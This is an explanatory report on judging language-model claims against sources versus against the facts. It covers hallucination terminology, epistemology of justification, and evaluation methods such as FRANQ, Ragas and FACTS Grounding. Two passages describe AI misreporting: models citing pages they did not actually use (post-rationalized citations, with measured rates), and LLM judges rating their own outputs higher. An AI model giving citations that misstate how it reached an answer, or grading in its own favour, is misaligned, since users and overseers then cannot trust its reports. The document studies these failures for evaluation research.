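# Source support and factual truth in evaluating AI model claims

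## Support and truth as separate standards

When a language model makes a factual claim, an evaluator can check whether a document, such as a web page the model cited, supports the claim, or whether the claim is true. The two checks agree whenever the document is correct and complete on the point, but they can disagree when it contains an error or leaves something out. Researchers often report both kinds of result under the same names, such as "faithfulness" and "hallucination", so readers have to find out which check produced a given number.

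A *claim* is a single statement, taken from a model's output, that can be true or false. A *source* is the identified text against which someone checks the claim. A claim is *supported* if the source gives sufficient grounds for it, even if the source is wrong. It is *true* if it matches how things are, regardless of what the source contains. Picking the claims out of an answer takes some judgement. "The steel bridge opened in 1931" contains one claim about the bridge's material and another about its opening date, and each needs its own verdict. As Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, an evaluator should also preserve hedges when listing an answer's claims, and not turn "X is likely true" into "X is true".

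### A leaflet with a wrong date

Take an invented case. A tourist leaflet describes a steel bridge and gives its opening year as 1932. The bridge really is steel, but it opened in 1931. The leaflet has nothing about who designed it. A model with the leaflet in front of it might produce any of these claims:

| Claim | Against the leaflet | Against the facts |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is steel | Supported | True |
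| It opened in 1932 | Supported | False |
| It opened in 1931 | Unsupported (the leaflet contradicts it) | True |
| The designer was A (the real name) | Unsupported (absent from the leaflet) | True |
| It opened in 1950 | Unsupported (the leaflet contradicts it) | False |

Which standard matters depends on the task. A summary of the leaflet should give 1932, because silently correcting the date would misreport what the leaflet says. If someone asks when the bridge opened, the answer should be 1931. A support check tests whether a claim is true once "according to the leaflet" is put in front of it, and it is true that, according to the leaflet, the bridge opened in 1932.

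The table also separates two ways a claim can be unsupported. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard names. Output that contradicts the source is "intrinsic" hallucination, and output that the source can neither support nor contradict is "extrinsic". In the survey's intrinsic example, an article gives 2019 as the year the US approved the first Ebola vaccine, and the summary gives 2021. In its extrinsic example, the summary of an article about the prospects for a COVID-19 vaccine adds that China has started clinical trials, which the article never mentions. Ji and colleagues note that extrinsic material may well be true and may even add helpful background, but that most researchers treat it with caution because it can't be verified from the source.

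An evaluator who treats claims the source contradicts the same as claims it doesn't address loses useful information. When a model answers "1931" and the leaflet has 1932, at least one of the dates must be wrong. The designer's name doesn't conflict with the leaflet, which never mentions it. Until the evaluator checks another source, the real name and a made-up one get the same verdict.

In practice, software does much of this checking. An *entailment model* is a classifier that takes two texts and estimates whether one follows from the other. Given the leaflet and the claim "it opened in 1932", it should return a high score even if the leaflet is wrong about the bridge, because its task is only to compare the two texts. An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades another model's output. It can assess either support or truth, so its instructions have to specify which one. Both tools are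 common in evaluations of *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), in which a system first fetches passages for a question and the model then answers with those passages in its input. A model can also answer without a document, using what it learned in training, which researchers call its *parametric knowledge*.

Neither column of the table covers *process faithfulness*, which is whether a citation or a written piece of reasoning reflects what actually produced the answer. Suppose a RAG system fetches a page from the city archive that correctly gives 1931, and the model answers "1931" and cites the page. The claim is supported and true, but the model may have taken the date from its parametric knowledge and then attached the page because it fitted. That would be *post-rationalization*, and the citation would not be faithful to the process that produced the answer.

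*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024), by Wallat and colleagues, gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany and already has the answer. The model may cite a document stating that Berlin is the capital, in which case the citation is correct, though for the wrong reason. Or it may cite a document about Berlin's nightlife because the word "Berlin" appears in it, in which case both the citation and the reason for it are wrong. The model gives the same answer both times and probably produces it in the same way.

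### True opinion and knowledge

Philosophers have long debated what a true belief needs to count as knowledge, and their answers match these checks fairly well. In Plato's *Meno*, Socrates imagines one man who knows the road to Larisa and another who has never been there but happens to have the right opinion about the way. Both will lead travellers to the town, so Meno asks why anyone should value knowledge more than right opinion. Socrates compares true opinions to the statues of Daedalus, which in legend ran away unless they were tied down. He says true opinions are good while they stay, but they soon leave unless one "makes them fast with causal reasoning".

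A model that outputs "1931" without any support is as useful as the archive to a visitor who only wants the date. But when someone produces the leaflet with a different date, a visitor who has seen the archive page has a reason to keep believing 1931. Without that reason, a visitor may well switch, even though 1931 is correct.

In *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?* (1963), Gettier argues against the view that knowledge is true belief plus a good justification. He assumes that a person can be justified in believing something false. He also assumes that justification survives deduction, so that anyone who justifiably believes P, sees that P entails Q and accepts Q for that reason is justified in believing Q as well.

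Suppose Smith and Jones apply for the same job. The company's president has assured Smith that Jones will get it, and Smith has counted ten coins in Jones's pocket. Smith concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. But Smith gets the job, and he also has ten coins in his pocket, though he doesn't realize it. His belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he does not know it, because he reached it by counting someone else's coins. In Gettier's other case, Smith has strong evidence that Jones owns a Ford and deduces "Either Jones owns a Ford, or Brown is in Barcelona", having picked the city at random. Jones turns out to be driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona.

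The leaflet can produce the same situation. A model may infer from "it opened in 1932" that the bridge opened in the 1930s. The leaflet supports that claim, and the claim is true, so it would pass both checks even though it rests on a wrong date. Harman (1973) proposed a principle that accounts for cases like this. He held that reasoning that essentially passes through a false conclusion, even an intermediate one, cannot give knowledge. To apply that principle, an evaluator has to check the model's reasoning steps as well as its answer.

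The leaflet's date is also what philosophers call misleading evidence. Thomas Kelly's *Notes to Evidence*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, roughly defines E as misleading evidence for p if E is evidence for p and p is false. Misleading evidence is therefore real evidence, unlike fake evidence, which only seems to meet the conditions for being evidence. So a person who follows misleading evidence can be reasonable. As Kelly's main entry on evidence puts it, "being mistaken is not the same as being unreasonable". A model that reads the leaflet and answers "1932" has used the document properly, even though the date is wrong.

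However, a claim can be supported without being justified. According to the same entry, whether a person is justified in believing something depends on how well their *total* evidence supports it, so good support from one part of that evidence is not enough. A support check is designed to use only one part, here the leaflet, and to leave out anything else the evaluator or the model may have to go on. Following the philosopher John Pollock, the entry distinguishes two ways that further evidence can defeat existing evidence. Learning that the leaflet's author guessed at dates would undercut the link between the leaflet and the opening year without favouring any other year. Finding the archive page would rebut the leaflet by supporting 1931. The support verdict stays the same in both cases, because the leaflet still gives 1932 and the claim "it opened in 1932" still follows from it.

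Misleading evidence can also make a true belief unjustified. In one of Harman's examples, your friend Donald has gone to Italy for the summer, and you saw him off at the airport. He writes letters saying he has moved to San Francisco and has someone there post them to you. Once you read them, you are no longer justified in believing that he is in Italy, though he is. (Harman thinks the letters undermine your knowledge even while they lie unopened in front of you, but this is more debatable, and he grants that some readers will have trouble evaluating such examples.) A model with the right date in its parametric knowledge and the leaflet with the wrong date in its input is in much the same position as you are after reading the letters.

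### Having evidence and relying on it

The case of the unused archive page, where the evidence is good, the answer is true and no step is false, requires another idea from epistemology, the *basing relation*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Basing Relation* defines it as the relation between a belief and a reason for which the person holds it. A person can have an excellent reason for a belief but hold it for a different reason.

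Bondy and Carter, in *Well-Founded Belief*, describe the standard distinction between *propositional* and *doxastic* justification. A person has propositional justification for a belief if they have good reasons for it, even if they hold it for bad reasons or do not hold it at all. They have doxastic justification only if they hold the belief in the right way. For beliefs that rest on reasons, this means holding the belief because of the good reasons. Korcz (1997), in *Recent Work On The Basing Relation*, makes the same distinction between a justified belief and one that is merely justifiable.

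If a model has the archive page in its input and answers "1931", its answer is, so to speak, justifiable. Process faithfulness concerns whether the answer is based on that page. The comparison needs only an answer, a passage that supports it, and a fact about whether the passage produced the answer, so it can be made without deciding whether language models have beliefs.

Bondy and Carter also report that most epistemologists now distinguish being justified from being able to produce a justification. They take from Korcz the case of someone who believes something on poor grounds and, only when pressed to defend it, notices that good reasons were available. The person could have produced those reasons before the challenge, but the belief did not rest on them. Post-rationalization closely resembles this case, with the request for a citation as the pressure. One difference is that the person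 may go on to believe for the good reasons, whereas a model that attaches a page to a finished answer leaves the answer unchanged.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the basis of a belief, and the same disagreement applies to a model's use of sources. On causal accounts, the reason has to cause the belief in the right way. The encyclopedia's entry on basing describes a version by Kevin McCain in which, roughly, X causes Y if changing X would change Y in a regular way. This suggests an experiment, and Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) ran a similar one in *Cited but Unused*. They call a citation correct if the passage entails the claim, and faithful if the passage also causally influenced the claim. To test for faithfulness, they replaced a fact with a false variant everywhere it appeared in the retrieved passages and asked the model again. In the bridge example, they would change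 1931 on the archive page to, say, 1960. If the model now answers "1960", it was using the page, and if it still answers "1931", it was not.

Abbas and colleagues found that, across six open models, between 1.2% and 15.7% of the claims they could test this way came from memory. The rate depends on how far the false date is from the true one. For one model, it was 4.6% when they moved the date by two to five years and 16.3% when they moved it by more than a century. The figures are therefore better evidence that the failure happens than of how often it happens.

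*Doxastic* accounts of basing instead require a further belief that the reason is a good one for holding the original belief. A citation looks a little like a public statement of such a belief. If that were enough, every model that cited a supporting page would count as relying on it, and process faithfulness would be the same as support. Few people who study citations would accept that, and the philosophical objection to doxastic accounts also gives reason to reject it. In the encyclopedia's example, a cult leader convinces a follower that the follower's belief in God is a good reason for everything else he believes. It still seems wrong to say that all his other beliefs are now based on his belief in God.

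The philosopher Marshall Swain took an intermediate position. He held, roughly, that a belief is based on a reason if the reason caused it or *would* have caused it had the actual cause been missing. On this view, many post-rationalized citations would pass, because a model without the date in its parametric knowledge would probably have read it off the page. The definition that Abbas and colleagues use excludes these citations.

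Swain was responding to a famous case by Keith Lehrer. A lawyer believes, because of tarot-style cards, that his client is innocent of one murder in a series of eight. He then works out a complicated and correct argument for the client's innocence. He sees that the argument is correct, but everyone wants the killer of all eight found so badly that he could not believe its conclusion without his faith in the cards. Lehrer thought the argument could still give the lawyer knowledge. Alvin Goldman thought it plainly could not if the cards alone determined the belief.

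The dispute is about what the lawyer knows. A juror who hears the argument can check it step by step, and the cards don't affect whether it works. A reader who follows the model's citation to the archive is in the same position. Abbas and colleagues write that a passage is evidence "lacking confirmatory power" if it agrees with a claim it did not produce, but that seems too strong for the bridge. The page is good evidence for 1931 however the model got the date. But the reader cannot conclude that the model gets its dates from archive pages, and that matters for the next question, when the model's memory may be wrong.

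### Two words with two meanings each

In the literature, "faithfulness" refers to both source support and process faithfulness. Ji and colleagues define it as staying consistent and truthful to the provided source, the opposite of hallucination in their sense of the word. By this definition, the answer "1932" is faithful to the leaflet. Wallat and colleagues observe that earlier work on citations used the word similarly, for the extent to which the cited document supports the statement, which they call correctness. They reserve "citation faithfulness" for a causal dependence of the answer on the document. In that sense, the answer "1931" is unfaithful when it cites an archive page it didn't depend on, even though the page fully supports it. *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (2026) further divides process faithfulness into whether an answer relied on the cited passage and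 whether a chain of reasoning is faithful within itself.

Even the term "factuality" is used in two ways. Ji and colleagues report that some authors measure it against world knowledge, while others measure it against the input document, which makes it the same as source support. Ji and colleagues use the first definition, following the 2020 summarization study by Maynez and colleagues.

Liu and colleagues trace how the meaning of "hallucination" has changed. In machine translation, it meant a translation unrelated to the input sentence. In summarization, it meant content that the document did not support, even if the content was correct. In recent work, it often just means fluent text that is factually wrong. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked where he lives replies that he is a fictional character with no real address. A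 summarization researcher might call that reply a hallucination, while a researcher who works on open-ended questions might not.

Recent surveys tend to use "hallucination" for both meanings. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) defines it as nonfactual or unfaithful text and divides it into "factuality hallucination" and "faithfulness hallucination". Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, first defines the term as plausible but nonfactual content and later includes output that diverges from the provided context. The answer "1931" to a question about the leaflet is true, so it counts as a hallucination only in the later sense. Cossio acknowledges that the field's categories overlap and that researchers are still working them out.

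In their benchmark *HalluLens*, Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025) propose separating hallucination from factuality entirely. They define a hallucination as output inconsistent with the input or with the model's training data. If a document places the 2024 Olympics on Mars and a user asks where they took place according to the document, the answer "Paris" is true but still a hallucination, because it contradicts the document. If a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked after the Paris Games for the most recent Summer Games and names Tokyo, the answer is wrong but not a hallucination, because it is consistent with the training data. Bang and colleagues also change the meaning of "extrinsic". Ji and colleagues used it for output absent from the source, while *HalluLens* uses it for output inconsistent with the training data, so the same label can refer to different errors in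 the two papers.

Liu and colleagues propose to settle the matter with a single definition of hallucination that lets the evaluator choose the standard. The evaluator names a reference world W, which may be a document, a database or the facts at large, and a policy P for resolving conflicts between sources. A function labels each claim in an answer true, false or unknown relative to W and P, and the answer contains a hallucination if at least one claim is false. "1931" is a hallucination if W is the leaflet and P makes it the sole authority, while "1932" is a hallucination if W is the historical record.

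This usefully forces evaluators to state their standard, but it does not quite cover the older usage. The leaflet does not include the designer's name, so a claim naming the designer is unknown when judged against the leaflet alone, and the new definition does not count unknown claims as hallucinations. Ji and colleagues would count it as an extrinsic hallucination. To reach the same result, the evaluator would have to add a rule that the leaflet is complete and that anything missing from it is false.

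The rest of this report uses "supported" and "unsupported" to describe a claim's relation to a source, adding "contradicted" or "absent" where the difference matters. It uses "true" and "false" to describe a claim's relation to the world. "Process faithfulness" refers to whether a citation or written reasoning reflects what produced the answer. Where a paper's results use "faithfulness" or "hallucination", this report gives the term's meaning in that paper.

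## When support is evidence of truth

Checking whether a document supports a claim usually takes less work than finding out whether the claim is true, so evaluators would save a lot of effort if they could do only the first check. Whether that is enough depends on how often supported claims are true and how often unsupported claims are true.

Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put these rates into a formula, which is the starting point of FRANQ, their method for finding false claims in RAG answers. The retrieved passages either support a claim or they don't, so the chance that it is true splits into two parts:

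P(true) = P(supported) × P(true | supported) + P(unsupported) × P(true | unsupported)

The bar means "given that", so P(true | supported) is the share of supported claims that are true.

In an invented batch of 100 claims, 60 are supported and 40 are not. Of the supported claims, 57 (95%) are true, as are 20 (50%) of the unsupported ones. P(true) is therefore 0.60 × 0.95 + 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.77, so an evaluator who knows only that a claim came from this batch should give it a 77% chance of being true. Learning that the claim is supported raises the figure to 95%, and learning that it is unsupported lowers it to 50%. But an evaluator who treated every supported claim as true and every unsupported claim as false would get 23 claims wrong, 3 of them supported but false and 20 unsupported but true.

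Support is informative about truth only if supported and unsupported claims are true at different rates. If 77% of both groups were true, knowing whether a claim was supported would leave the estimate at 77%. A support check can fully replace a truth check only if nearly all supported claims are true and nearly all unsupported claims are false. Errors in sources reduce the share of supported claims that are true, which a later section covers. The share of unsupported claims that are true depends on what a model adds when it goes beyond its source, and researchers have found very different values for it.

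### Early counts from news summaries

Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had four systems summarize each of 500 BBC articles in one sentence. They used the BBC journalist's own introductory sentence as a fifth summary. Three annotators read each of the 2,500 article-summary pairs and marked any words the article didn't support.

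The annotators sorted these words into intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations, in a slightly different sense from the one in Ji and colleagues' survey. Maynez and colleagues call a hallucination intrinsic if it misrepresents material in the document, and extrinsic if it adds material from outside. One article reported that Zac Goldsmith had won the Conservative nomination for mayor of London and named Sadiq Khan as his likely rival. A system wrote "Former London mayor Sadiq Khan", which is intrinsic because the system combined terms from the article, although the article doesn't address whether Khan had ever been mayor. It would probably be extrinsic under the survey's definition, which requires an intrinsic hallucination to contradict the source. Another summary correctly dated the election to 2016, which is extrinsic because the article didn't give the year.

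In a study of four summarization systems by Maynez and colleagues, all three annotators found unsupported words in 73% to 79% of each system's summaries. Most of this material was extrinsic, meaning that it added information not found in the source. The annotators then used Wikipedia and Google to judge whether the summaries with unsupported words were true. Maynez and colleagues concluded that over 90% of the extrinsic hallucinations were erroneous. When their figures for the four systems are added up, the annotators agreed that only about 6% of the summaries with extrinsic material were true. The best system, which started from the pretrained language model BERT, reached about 10%.

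That system's results fit the formula. The annotators found 26.9% of its summaries fully supported and judged about 10.7% of the remaining 73.1% to be true, which gives a total of 0.269 × 1 + 0.731 × 0.107, or about 35%. The 1 is an assumption, because Maynez and colleagues counted the supported summaries as factual without checking whether they were true. That assumption is probably close to right when the sources are BBC articles, but it means that they measured only one of the two conditional probabilities.

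They also left out the journalists' sentences because they presumed these were factual. Yet 76.9% of those sentences contained unsupported words, about the same share as for the systems. If that presumption is right, the journalists' unsupported details were nearly always true, while summaries with outside material from these systems were nearly always false. P(true | unsupported) therefore depends heavily on who or what wrote the text.

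A year later, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, got a much higher figure from the same collection of BBC articles. They labelled 2,838 entities, such as people, places, dates and numbers, in 800 summaries by the model BART. The articles supported 1,921 of the entities. Of those BART had added from outside the articles, 441 (about 51%) were factual and 421 were not. The other 55 entities were intrinsic errors, which they set aside. In one summary, BART correctly expanded the article's "Mr Juncker" to "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker".

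The two studies measured different things, so their results do not show that true additions rose from under 10% to 51% in a year. Maynez and colleagues judged whole summaries, while Cao and colleagues labelled each entity separately. When whole summaries are judged, one wrong detail makes a summary false even if its other additions are right. The summary with the correct "2016" also invented a Conservative MP called Zac Goldwin, so it counted as not factual. If a summary contains three additions, each with an independent 50% chance of being true, all three will be true only one time in eight. The studies also used different models and labelling rules. Maynez and colleagues counted a summary as true only if all three annotators did. Cao and colleagues labelled an entity non-factual if they could find nothing online to prove or disprove it.

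Their data also suggest how well a support check would work as a truth check. If we treat supported entities as true, as they did, even a perfect support check would wrongly reject the 441 factual additions, about 16% of the entities excluding intrinsic errors. In their tests, looking for the entity in the article was 93% accurate for judging support but only 81% accurate for judging truth. A classifier that also used the probability a language model assigned to the entity, with and without the article, raised accuracy on truth to 91%. False additions tended to have low probabilities in both cases.

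Later counts vary just as much. In a hand-checked sample of about 100 unsupported statements from newer models' summaries, *HALoGEN* (2025) classes only 17 as extrinsic errors, and 11 of those came from one small model. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (Ding, Luo and colleagues, 2025) labels 2,044 sentences from summaries by models that included GPT-5. About 9% of the sentences didn't follow from the document alone but did once the annotators added outside knowledge. Another 12% had no backing from either. So outside knowledge supported roughly 43% of the sentences that went beyond the document without contradicting it. For GPT-5, only 6% of sentences were fabricated or contradicted the document, while 16% fell into the categories for uncertain cases. Across the whole dataset, almost all the sentences in those categories needed outside knowledge.

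### Mostly true, mostly unsupported

The dataset that Fadeeva and colleagues built for FRANQ has longer answers and a much higher rate of true additions. They took 44 of its 76 questions from an existing benchmark, choosing those where models' answers had contained the most hallucinated claims. GPT-4 wrote the other 32, on technical subjects such as how solar power generates electricity. Four small models each answered the questions with three Wikipedia passages in their input. GPT-4o split the answers into claims, and a version of GPT-4o with web search labelled each claim for support in the passages and for factual truth. People then rechecked every claim labelled false or unverifiable.

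For Llama 3B, 91.0% of the 1,782 claims were true. The passages supported 37.3% of the claims and didn't support 62.6%, and the remaining 0.1% had no clear support label. Even if all the supported and unclear claims were true, they would make up only 37.4% of all claims, so at least 53.6% were true but unsupported. Dividing by 62.6% shows that at least about 86% of the unsupported claims were true. Across the four models, the same calculation gives minimums of 79% to 86%.

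In a validation sample, about 10% of the automatic "true" labels were wrong, and nobody rechecked the "true" labels in the main dataset. If those had the same error rate, the minimum for Llama 3B would drop from 86% to about 73%, still far above any figure for the news summaries.

The prompt explains much of the difference. The researchers asked the model for equal numbers of claims from the passages and from its own knowledge, so the high share of unsupported claims follows from their instructions. A model also has a good chance of being right when it can choose what to add on a familiar subject. A system told to stay within its passages might add fewer claims, and a different share of them might be true.

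It's tempting to read these totals as showing that support made no difference to truth, or that it made a little. In fact they fit either reading, as well as the opposite one. About 9% of the claims were false or unverifiable, and the result depends on where those claims fell:

| Where the 9% fell | Supported claims that were true | Unsupported claims that were true |
|---|---|---|
| All among unsupported claims | 100% | 86% |
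| Evenly across both groups | 91% | 91% |
| All among supported claims | 76% | 100% |

To decide between these rows, we need to know how many claims were both supported and true. In *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025) had people judge both support and truth for 93,322 sentences from answers to search queries at the Chinese company Tencent. They report that 86.86% of the sentences were correct, but not how many of the correct sentences were supported.

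Their experiments indirectly suggest that judging support helps a model judge correctness slightly better. A model trained to judge only whether each sentence was correct had an F1 score of 0.319 for finding incorrect sentences, while one trained to judge support first and then correctness scored 0.324. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of flagged sentences that were wrong with the share of wrong sentences that the model flagged. Training the second model to write out its reasoning between the two verdicts raised its score to 0.338.

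### How FRANQ scores a claim

FRANQ estimates the terms of the formula separately for each claim. It uses AlignScore, a model trained to measure how well one text agrees with another, to estimate the chance that the passages support the claim. It then estimates how likely the claim is to be true if the passages support it and how likely if they don't.

For supported claims in long answers, FRANQ uses the probability that the answering model gave the claim's words when the question and passages were in its input. A supported claim can still be a wrong answer, for instance if the model picks the wrong name out of a passage, and a low probability may reveal that. Fadeeva and colleagues assume that an unsupported claim came from the model's parametric knowledge, so for these claims FRANQ removes the passages, runs the same words through the model again and uses their new probability.

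Each of these raw probabilities is the product of the probabilities of many small pieces of text, so a long claim can get a tiny number even when the model gives each piece a high probability. The main version of FRANQ uses a few hundred labelled claims to convert the raw numbers into realistic chances that a claim is true, with one conversion for supported claims and another for unsupported ones.

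One answer in the dataset claimed that the best time to harvest chestnuts was during their 10–30 day ripening window. The retrieved passage mentioned the window but didn't describe it as the best time, and AlignScore gave the claim 0.61. Suppose the other two estimates, after conversion, were a 0.9 chance that the claim is true if the passage supports it and a 0.7 chance if it doesn't. FRANQ would calculate the overall chance that the claim is true as 0.61 × 0.9 + 0.39 × 0.7, or about 0.82. Fadeeva and colleagues also tried rounding the support score to yes or no, which generally gave worse results.

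Some version of FRANQ came first in seven of the eight comparisons on the long answers, which covered two measures and four models. The winning version varied, though, and the scores were low. One measure, PR-AUC, is roughly the share of flagged claims that are really false, averaged over stricter and looser cut-offs. With Llama 3B, about 6% of the claims that could be checked were false, so flagging claims at random would score about 0.06. The main version of FRANQ scored 0.140 and its closest rival 0.124. FRANQ's score is more than twice what chance would give, but most of its flags would still be false alarms.

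For short answers to trivia-style questions, FRANQ replaces the two truth estimates with measures of how much the model's repeated answers to the same question vary. Averaged over four question sets, the main version came first on both evaluation measures for every model except one, where it came second on one of them. Some margins were tiny, such as 0.631 against 0.629 for Llama 3B.

In a smaller test on Llama 3B's long answers, Fadeeva and colleagues examined whether AlignScore could tell true claims from false ones when looking only at unsupported claims. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim gets a higher score than a randomly chosen false one. A perfect score is 1, and guessing gives 0.5. AlignScore got 0.477, so it did no better than chance. Llama 3B's own probability for the claim, with the passages removed, got 0.667.

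AlignScore was good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones, with an AUROC of 0.856. Across all claims in these answers, support was weak evidence of truth. On the second of the two measures, which runs from 0 for random rejection of claims to 1 for perfect rejection, AlignScore alone scored between 0.06 and 0.23 for the four models. But among claims that went beyond the passages, how closely a claim resembled them did not indicate whether it was true.

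### Whether true additions are acceptable

If most unsupported claims can be true, it matters whether an evaluator counts them as errors. Maynez and colleagues noted in 2020 that researchers had no consensus on whether to do so, and researchers still have none.

Maynez and colleagues accept additions that are factual and improve the summary. They argue that people naturally draw on background knowledge when they summarize, and that readers often want them to. For example, writing a good sports report requires understanding the game, and a summary for a particular audience should reflect what that audience needs. Cao and colleagues similarly argue that adding Juncker's title helps a reader who doesn't know who he is. Fadeeva and colleagues go further and argue that "hallucination" in RAG should mean factual error, because catching false claims matters more than catching unsupported ones.

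Other papers count every unsupported claim as an error. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instructs its LLM judge to use no outside knowledge and to reject a statement if it adds any detail missing from the document, "even a plausible one". It also instructs the answering model to use only what the passages state. *MAM-AI* (2026), which describes a medical question-answering system for nurses and midwives in Zanzibar, treats any clinical claim that goes beyond the retrieved text as unfaithful. It does not count leaving something out or declining to answer as unfaithful, because doing so "invents nothing".

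The main reason for the strict rule, given in Ji and colleagues' survey, is that nobody can verify an addition from the source. Ding and colleagues add that sticking to the source is especially important in high-stakes fields like finance and healthcare. A midwife who reads a correct dose and an invented one in the same answer cannot use the retrieved guideline to tell them apart if it contains neither.

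Part of the disagreement is about tasks. Summarizing a document and answering an open question call for different standards, but so can two summarization tasks. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) compared human-written summaries with those of five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, on five datasets. The instructions to the models forbade outside information on four datasets but invited explanations of technical terms on the fifth, which consists of science news. The fifth was the only dataset where the human summaries scored below the models' average when checked against the source alone, and their scores recovered when the researchers checked the claims against outside knowledge. The source-only check had marked writers down for doing what the task called for.

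The rest of the disagreement is about what to do when nobody knows whether a particular addition is true. Suppose an unsupported claim has probability q of being true, is worth b to the reader if it is, and does harm k if it isn't. Keeping it does more good than harm on average only if q × b is greater than (1 − q) × k, that is, if q is greater than k / (b + k). If a false claim does as much harm as a true one does good, q has to be above 50%. The additions in the FRANQ dataset would easily exceed that threshold, while those of the 2020 summarizers would fall below it. If a false claim does 19 times as much harm, the threshold rises to 95%, and even the FRANQ additions might not reach it. So someone who values true additions can still have good reason to ban all additions from a medical system, at least until there is a reliable way to pick out the true ones.

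An evaluator can also put off the decision by giving these claims their own label. Ding and colleagues use "Out-Dependent" for sentences that follow from the document only with the help of outside knowledge. In one example, an article says that the golfer Jack Nicklaus was the youngest person to wear a green jacket, and the summary says he was the youngest to win the Masters. A golf fan who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would call the summary supported, but someone who doesn't follow golf would not. LLM judges seem to behave like the golf fan. When Ding and colleagues gave several models the definitions and asked them to sort the sentences, the models missed most of the Out-Dependent ones, usually labelling them as supported by the document.

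## Checking an answer against retrieved documents

The counts in the previous section depended on someone deciding whether a passage supported a claim. In a RAG system, a *grounding check* applies the same test to a whole answer, usually with an LLM judge.

Suppose a user asks when a town's bridge opened, and the system retrieves this passage from the city archive: "The steel bridge opened in 1931, after three years of construction. It replaced a ferry." The model's answer is "The steel bridge opened in 1931, after three years of construction. It replaced a ferry, and the mayor cut the ribbon."

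The judge splits this answer into claims, pairs each claim with the retrieved text, and decides whether the text entails it:

| Claim | Matching text | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge is steel | "The steel bridge" | Supported |
| It opened in 1931 | "opened in 1931" | Supported |
| Construction took three years | "after three years of construction" | Supported |
| It replaced a ferry | "It replaced a ferry" | Supported |
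| The mayor cut the ribbon | None | Unsupported |

The last step is to calculate the share of claims that the text supports. *Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023), which describes a widely used evaluation toolkit, defines this share as F = |V| / |S|, where |S| is the number of claims and |V| is the number that the judge found supported. The paper calls F "faithfulness", meaning source support. Here F is 4/5, or 0.8, and it would be the same whether or not the mayor cut the ribbon.

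Each step can change the score. *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* (Ispas, Simon and colleagues, 2025) splits "Albert Einstein was born in Barcelona Spain, 1879" into three claims: that he was born in Spain, in Barcelona and in 1879. If the source supports only the year, the score is 1/3. A judge that kept "Barcelona, Spain" together would find two claims and give the same sentence 1/2.

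When the evidence is spread over several documents, the verdict can depend on whether the judge sees them together. *Ragas* gives the judge all the retrieved text at once, but *Seeing Through the MiRAGE* (2025), which adapts the method to video and other media, checks each claim against one document at a time because of limits on input length. Suppose one document dates the bridge to 1931 and another dates the town's first tram to 1935. Together they support the claim that the bridge is older than the trams, but a judge that sees them separately should reject it because neither document supports it alone.

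### Ragas, RAGTruth and FACTS Grounding

Ragas needs no human labels, because a language model both splits the answer into claims and judges them. RAGTruth, a dataset that Niu and colleagues published in 2024, uses human labels. According to Ding and colleagues, crowd workers labelled answers from models such as GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 word by word. In the bridge answer, an annotator would mark only "the mayor cut the ribbon". These labels show where an answer departs from its source, and they don't depend on how a sentence is split into claims. But people have to make them, so they are more useful for testing automatic detectors than for checking every answer a system gives.

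Google DeepMind's FACTS Grounding benchmark uses LLM judges but passes or fails each answer as a whole. *The FACTS Grounding Leaderboard* (Jacovi, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes 1,719 prompts, each of which includes a document and a request that calls for a long answer, and tells the model to use only the document. An answer passes if the document or the rest of the prompt supports every claim that needs support, which excludes greetings and the like. The bridge answer, which scored 0.8 under Ragas, would fail because its claim about the mayor is unsupported.

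Long answers are much more likely to fail this rule. If every claim had an independent 95% chance of being supported, an answer with five claims would pass 77% of the time and one with 20 claims only 36% of the time. On average, Ragas would score each answer 0.95.

The original benchmark averaged the scores of three judges, Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Jacovi and colleagues used several judges because models tend to favour their own answers, and they found these models rated their own outputs 3.23% higher on average. The judges also differed a lot in strictness. On the public prompts, Gemini passed 80.8% of the answers from GPT-4o mini, Claude passed 71.4% and GPT-4o passed 62.1%.

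### How well judges agree with people

Es and colleagues report that Ragas agreed with human annotators 95% of the time about which of two answers was more faithful to a Wikipedia page. They had ChatGPT write questions about 50 pages on events from 2022 onwards, then answer each question once with the page's introduction and once without it. When they simply asked ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10, its ratings matched the annotators' choices 72% of the time.

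This was a fairly easy test, though. The events came after the model's reported training cutoff, so the answer written without the page would often have been guesswork. Ispas and colleagues also list the 95% in their "best case" column, which counts it as a success when both answers get the same score.

Deciding whether a single answer is fully grounded seems much harder. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) replaced the three original judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and compared their ratings with human ratings of 320 answers. The paper's figures imply that people rated 252 answers as grounded and 68 as ungrounded. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 35 of the ungrounded answers and failed 42 of the grounded ones. GPT-5 was stricter, passing 22 of the ungrounded answers but failing 69 of the grounded ones.

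Overall, Gemini's verdicts matched people's on 76% of the answers and GPT-5's on 72%. A judge that passed every answer would have matched on 79% without catching any errors, so Cheng and colleagues chose their judges by a measure that weights performance on grounded and ungrounded answers equally.

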